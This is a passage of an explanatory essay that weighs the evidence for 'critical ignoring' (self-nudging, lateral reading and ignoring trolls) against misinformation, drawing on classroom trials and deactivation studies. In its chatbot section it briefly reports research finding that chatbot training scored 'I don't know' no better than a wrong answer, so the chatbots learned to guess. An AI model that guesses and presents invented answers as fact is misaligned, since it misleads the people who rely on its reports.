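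If AI does make sound items rarer, screening becomes more valuable. If one item in ten is sound, a reader who doesn't screen finds about one sound item an hour, while a reader who screens with the same error rates as before finds two or three. But AI also makes it easy to produce fluent articles with professional layouts and reference lists. More unsound items will get past a reader who judges by appearance, which could cancel the gain.

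### Whether people can tell what to ignore

Kozyreva and colleagues concede that critical ignoring takes knowledge, because people must recognise the warning signs of an untrustworthy source before they can ignore it. Critical ignoring may therefore be hardest for the people who most need protection.

How well readers choose what to ignore depends largely on which signs they look for. The Week suggests being wary of content that is polarising, appeals to common sense instead of evidence, cites no credible sources or blames a scapegoat. Readers can check for these signs in seconds, but publishers can avoid most of them almost as easily. Wineburg's team asked 3,446 American high school students to judge a website that claimed to provide factual reports on climate science, and reminded them that they could search anywhere online. Most stayed on the site, reading its "About" page and studying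 its graphs and technical reports. Fewer than 2% discovered that the fossil fuel industry backed it, and they did so by leaving the site and searching.

The quickest judgements are therefore not very reliable compared with the slower method. Wineburg reports that students in an online nutrition course learned to use the slower method, which supports the claim that people can acquire the skill. It is less clear whether they will make the effort for every unfamiliar source when nobody is testing them.

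The education writer Stephen Downes, responding to Wineburg's 2021 essay, objects to warning readers about unknown sites in a way that implies well-known ones are harmless. Any source can mislead, and propaganda and talk radio did so long before the web. Millar gives the example of a 2020 study, which found that Donald Trump's false claims of voter fraud reached huge numbers of Americans largely because the traditional news media kept reporting them. A reader who filtered sources by reputation would not have excluded those reports.

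People can also see warning signs where there are none. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, argues that non-experts who think they have caught experts in an error should usually assume that the mistake is their own. Some climate sceptics, for example, think scientists switched from "global warming" to "climate change" to explain away cold winters. If these sceptics ignored every source that seemed to be making excuses, they would ignore climate scientists, who know most about the subject.

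### Echo chambers

Some communities teach their members to ignore nearly everyone else. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) calls these communities echo chambers and distinguishes them from epistemic bubbles, which merely omit outside voices, often by accident. A person in a bubble can recover by hearing what they have missed, but in an echo chamber, outside evidence may strengthen the group's beliefs. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control all outsiders and will make them deny it. Every denial then confirms the prediction, so the followers trust the leader more.

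Something similar happened with Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about child trafficking at a pizza restaurant. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Members of the online forum where the theory had grown decided he was a paid actor.

Members of an echo chamber could easily feel that they are practicing critical ignoring, since they judge sources by warning signs and refuse to waste attention on those they distrust. Nguyen thinks people need such shortcuts because nobody can assess every expert personally. One of Nguyen's own is to discount the moral and social views of anyone who supports therapy to change people's sexual orientation. Echo chambers abuse this normal practice by discrediting outsiders simply because they are outsiders.

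Critical ignoring has a safeguard against this, but it only helps people who trust at least some outsiders. In its teaching advice on the subject, the Association for Psychological Science recommends checking claims with third parties, especially those likely to disagree, which is the reverse of what members of an echo chamber do. A member who looks up a favourite source will dismiss the critics they find, or pick out the results that agree. Hertwig and colleagues themselves quote the philosopher Michael Lynch, who called the internet both "the world's best fact-checker and the world's best bias confirmer".

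Critical ignoring is thus a good example of ecological rationality, because it works for people who already have a roughly accurate idea of whom to trust and can make matters worse for people who don't. Ordinary readers face a milder version of the problem. In the worked example, the reader wrongly rejects three sound items. This does little harm if the mistakes are random, but if all three items come from political opponents, the reader starts to build an epistemic bubble.

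### Teaching readers or changing platforms

Even if all five steps were sound, they would show only that teaching critical ignoring does some good. Schools also need to know how much good it does, and whether something else would do more.

Millar thinks there is no method that most people can reasonably be expected to use and that would largely protect them from misinformation on social media. Giving up social media would protect them, but it is too much to ask of those who rely on it for news and contact with friends. He thinks the gains from education would be "distinctly marginal" and that only changes to the information environment will work.

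This standard is demanding. A skill that reduced a person's exposure to falsehoods by a fifth would fail it, but might still be worth teaching in a few lessons. Much of Millar's evidence also concerns a different remedy, reading more good journalism. He shows that a correction usually removes only part of a false belief and that its effect soon fades, which is a reason to avoid the falsehood, as critical ignoring recommends.

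Levy defends a similar position, epistemic environmentalism, which holds that the best way to improve people's beliefs is to improve their surroundings rather than to train them in critical thinking. According to Levy, people develop the ability to judge speakers by their competence, their motives and the plausibility of their claims as they grow up, and training can improve this ability only very slightly. The students who trusted the climate website were responding sensibly to misleading signs of expertise, so their mistake need not count against this account. Levy could reply that it would be better to remove such signs than to train every reader to see through them.

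Kozyreva and colleagues accept much of this. They describe platforms' moderation policies and design choices as the first line of defence, and say that teaching people to ignore is no substitute for reform. They still want people to learn the skill, which they think can restore some autonomy to users whose attention the platforms compete for. Mims adds that individuals have to protect themselves because nobody has cleaned up the media. He compares social media with Cleveland's Cuyahoga River, which was so polluted in the 1960s that it repeatedly caught fire. But the comparison better supports Levy and Millar's argument, since the fires led to the Clean Water Act and a new federal agency.

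Pavličić Cerović and Nedeljković defend education more strongly in *It's not just the Web, It's the Spider as well*. They argue that structural reformers treat users as passive recipients, although users create and share much of the misleading content. They also doubt that governments or technology companies, given the power to decide what is false, would use it only in the interests of truth.

Their proposals go well beyond critical ignoring, however. They want students to understand how platforms select content, how their own biases affect their judgement, and how strangers might misread what they post. Someone who recognises a false claim and shares it to mock it still helps it spread. Teaching all this would take more classroom time than a few lessons on what to ignore, so schools would have to teach less of something else.

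## Self-nudging, lateral reading and ignoring trolls

Whether critical ignoring deserves classroom time depends on how well its three strategies work. No published trial appears to have taught all three together and compared the students with others who weren't taught them. The Association for Psychological Science offers a classroom guide for teachers, but it is not a trial. The evidence therefore comes from studies of the separate strategies.

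### Self-nudging

Someone who self-nudges makes a distraction harder to reach or less appealing before it tempts them. They might set a daily time limit on an app, switch the phone's screen to greyscale, or delete the app. Ordinary nudging differs in that someone else arranges the person's choices.

With self-nudging, one decision made in a calm moment replaces many small struggles later. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (Goodsett, 2026) cites research by Duckworth and colleagues in which putting a distracting device in another room improved students' study habits more than relying on self-control did.

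The closest test of a digital self-nudge is a study of one sec, an app that makes people wait briefly when they try to open a distracting app and then lets them cancel. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. The users cancelled 36% of their attempts to open distracting apps, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. In a separate experiment, the option to cancel helped most and the delay also helped, but a message inviting people to reflect did not. The 280 users had chosen to use one sec, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much they would have cut down anyway.

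Other trials remove more of the temptation, but they pay people to take part. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Kozyreva and colleagues report in their 2022 article on critical ignoring, quoted by Nieman Lab, that this freed about 60 minutes a day for offline activities and slightly raised well-being. Participants' political views became less polarised, although their feelings towards the other side did not improve. They also knew less about political news.

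The researchers paid participants to leave Facebook, so the participants were not self-nudging. The trial shows what happens when people are off Facebook, but not how many could stay off it on their own. Participants did keep using Facebook less after the payments stopped, which is somewhat encouraging.

A larger paid trial found very small benefits. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues compared people who deactivated an account for six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who deactivated one for only a week. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

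In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter measure by asking 467 people to install an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks but left calls and texts working. Attention, mental health and well-being all improved on average, and 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three. However, 87.5% would do so by chance if each measure were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. The comparison with people who had not yet started the block is better evidence. Only about a quarter of participants kept the block running for most of the two weeks, so few people may manage a self-nudge this strict.

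A more basic objection is that self-nudging mostly reduces time online, which may be the wrong target. Pedro De Bruyckere (2026), in *Social media and young people's mental health*, describes a Swedish study that followed more than 3,000 young people for five years. After the researchers accounted for initial differences between participants, hours spent on social media did not predict later mental health. Da (2026), in *Student Notebook*, similarly argues that time alone cannot explain what students do online or how it makes them feel.

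A time limit also cuts good and bad content alike, as the loss of political knowledge in the Facebook trial suggests. Kozyreva and colleagues answer that self-nudging is meant to give people back control over their surroundings, not to optimise what they read. By that standard, a time limit succeeds if someone spends less time on an app they wanted to use less. But it offers little protection against misinformation unless the user also removes unreliable sources. *Enhancing critical thinking skills and media literacy in initial vocational education* recommends giving students a list of websites that have carried false or satirical articles. A student could block those sites, but somebody has to check them first.

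### Lateral reading

A lateral reader who arrives at the website of an unfamiliar health institute almost immediately opens a new tab and searches for the institute's name. They look through the results before choosing one, a habit called click restraint. If a reliable newspaper reports that a vitamin company funds the institute, they may not need to go back to the site. The method should work because publishers control how their own pages look but have much less control over what others write about them.

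In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) identified the strategy by watching 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and judge it by features such as its logo. The fact-checkers left the page and needed only seconds to decide whether a source was trustworthy. But the groups were small, and fact-checkers also know a lot about which sources to trust, so the comparison cannot show how much the strategy helps by itself.

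Classroom trials are more informative about this. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) trained teachers across an American school district to give a series of lessons. In *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) compared sections of a college civics course that had the same instructors but different lessons. Two later trials in Europe used much shorter teaching. In *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, Martini, Floris and colleagues (2025) showed classes a video, and in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Nygren, Efimova and Gesser-Edelsburg (2025) tested a workshop.

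| Trial | Students compared | Teaching | Time of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineburg and colleagues | 499, US high schools | Six 50-minute lessons | After the lessons | Better judgement of sources |
| Brodsky and colleagues | 230, US college | Six class sessions, three online assignments | About two weeks after the last session | More lateral reading, better judgement |
| Martini and colleagues | 1,232, Italian schools | 21-minute video | Straight after the video | No significant gain |
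| Nygren and colleagues | 260, one Swedish school | Half-hour workshop and discussion | Three months later | No significant gain |

Martini and colleagues estimated the effect of the district lessons at 0.34 standard deviations, so the average student who took them did better than about 63% of those who did not.

The table suggests that students need several lessons, but the trials differ in other ways too. An earlier study of the Swedish workshop found an effect of 0.65 standard deviations soon afterward, so a short session can help at first. The benefit may have faded by the time Nygren and colleagues tested for it. Their trial could also have missed a modest benefit. They planned for 1,000 students, enough to detect an effect of about 0.33, but ended with 260 in this comparison. They also could not fully control how the school assigned classes to groups.

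The clearest finding from Sweden is that few students looked anything up, even after the workshop. Three months later, only 13% said they had used a search engine or a similar tool while judging the test posts, about the same as before. The workshop could therefore hardly improve their judgement through lateral reading.

The Italian trial had similar results. Students who reported reading laterally judged posts more accurately, though they may have been more able or more careful to begin with. The video led somewhat more students to read laterally, but too few to raise average accuracy. The researchers relied on students' own reports, and Brodsky and colleagues cite evidence that such reports often don't match behaviour.

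Martini and colleagues also found that students who had not yet seen a video rejected 77% of unsound science posts but accepted only 32% of sound ones. These students needed more help trusting good information than rejecting bad information. Advice to ignore more could lead them to reject even more sound posts. Lateral reading might help, since checking an unfamiliar source can also show that it is reliable.

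### Searches that mislead

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles. Those who searched online first were more likely to believe the false articles, by about 19% in one experiment. The effect was greatest for people whose searches returned unreliable sites. Some had searched for an article's headline, which tends to bring up other pages repeating the same story.

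Most of these participants had no training in lateral reading, so the experiments are evidence against simply telling people to look things up, but weaker evidence about people who know how to choose a search term and a result. But trained readers still face the same search results, and Nygren and colleagues warn that lateral reading can lead people without background knowledge to poor evidence. When a story is new, searching for the publisher should be safer than searching for the claim, because reliable outlets may have already written about the publisher but not yet examined the claim. A trial that taught some participants to search for the publisher, and then gave everyone the same new false stories, would show how much the training protects them.

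### The willpower objection

Goodsett accepts that lateral reading works but doubts that people will keep doing it. A student has to stop and check just when a post confirms what they believe or comes from an influencer they feel they know. Goodsett thinks librarians should spend more time helping students change what reaches them, by choosing reliable news sources in advance and cutting back on platforms that deliver mostly poor information.

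The low rate of searching in the Swedish trial supports this objection. So does *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*, which calls lateral reading promising but reports mixed findings on whether people apply training against bias outside the classroom. Yet Goodsett's remedy is close to self-nudging, and it also takes effort at the start. A student who thinks influencers are as reliable as journalists has little reason to rearrange their feed. They also need a way to tell which sources are good, and lateral reading is one. Checking a handful of sources once and then following them takes less willpower than checking every post.

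### Checking a chatbot

Chatbots make lateral reading harder because an answer may come without a visible publisher to look up. In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and the writer Nadav Ziv argue that young people judge content by how it looks and sounds, and that AI can make even invented material persuasive. In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words That Are Essential to Learning* (2025), they trace part of the problem to training. They cite research from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which found that a chatbot got the same training score for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer, so guessing could not lower its score.

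In *Think Your Students Know More About AI Than You Do?* (2026), Wineburg and Ziv tell teachers about four things their students do not understand about AI. An earlier essay in Education Week (2024) criticizes teachers for telling students to judge AI answers by feel, and recommends proven search strategies instead. In *What students should check before trusting an AI answer* (2026), Mary McVee, a professor at the University at Buffalo, advises students to open the sources a chatbot cites and check whether they support its answer.

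That check shows whether the chatbot reported its source accurately, but not whether the source is reliable. For that, the student has to look up the source as well, as they would after any other search. Doing both takes longer than reading the answer, which is a problem if the student was already short of willpower.

### Ignoring trolls

A user who follows the do-not-feed-the-trolls heuristic does not reply to a provocation or share it to mock it, but may block and report the person who posted it. Kozyreva and colleagues argue that science deniers use arguments to create the appearance of a debate where none exists. Replies may also help a post spread, since ranking algorithms favour popular content.

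Ignoring trolls would help most if a few people caused most of the trouble. Kozyreva and colleagues cite a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that 12 people were behind nearly 65% of the antivaccine material on Facebook and Twitter over two months in early 2021. Facebook disputed the figure, saying that the analysis of its platform covered only 483 pieces of content from 30 groups. According to the company, the 12 people accounted for about 0.05% of all views of vaccine-related content on Facebook.

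The campaigners' percentage is a share of antivaccine posts in a sample, while Facebook's is a share of views of all vaccine content, including advice from doctors and governments. Twelve people could account for most antivaccine posts and still receive very few of those views. Neither figure gives their share of the views of antivaccine content, which would better show how much users could gain by ignoring them.

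There is little direct evidence that the heuristic works. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* lists prompts about trolls among the new ideas that need more basic testing. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* tested seven messages meant to make discussion more civil, and none reduced the spread of harmful content, so prompts about trolls may also do little.

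Many people already ignore false posts, often for reasons unrelated to strategy. Some interviewees in *How the General Public Navigates Health Misinformation on Social Media* said they kept quiet because they doubted their expertise or feared conflict. Advice not to reply may only justify what these people would have done anyway.

Silence can also harm people who have already seen the claim. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six experiments on how to limit a science denier's influence on an audience. Leaving the denier unanswered did the most damage to people's attitudes towards vaccination and other behaviour that science supports. Either giving the facts or explaining the denier's misleading techniques reduced the damage. The researchers found no sign that replying backfired, or that combining both kinds of reply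 worked better than using one.

In these experiments, everyone had already heard the denier, and those assigned a reply heard it too. Online, a reply may bring the claim to new people and fail to reach many who saw the original. Suppose 1,000 people have read a false post and each suffers one unit of harm. A good reply halves the harm for anyone who reads both, but it also draws in 600 new readers who see both. If all the original readers see the reply, total harm falls from 1,000 units to 800. If only 200 of them do, it rises to 1,200. A reply therefore makes more sense in a live debate, or under a post that is already popular, than under one that few people have noticed.

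The target of a troll's insults may save time and distress by not answering, and may deny the troll the reaction they wanted. But if everyone else stays silent too, the target may feel abandoned and onlookers may think the abuse is acceptable. Other users can support the target without arguing with the troll.

A reply sometimes even changes the abuser's behaviour. *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment* (Hangartner et al., 2021) reports an experiment with 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Some received replies asking them to consider how their words hurt people, which slightly reduced the number of xenophobic posts they wrote over the next four weeks. Replies that used jokes or warned of consequences had no consistent effect. The finding may not extend to trolls who post insults to get a response, since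 even a kind reply gives them one.

Kozyreva and colleagues agree that nobody should have to deal with abuse and disinformation alone, and they want platforms to respond when individuals do not. Until platforms do so reliably, ignoring trolls makes more sense for the target of an attack than for a bystander with relevant knowledge, who can correct a widely seen claim for other readers.
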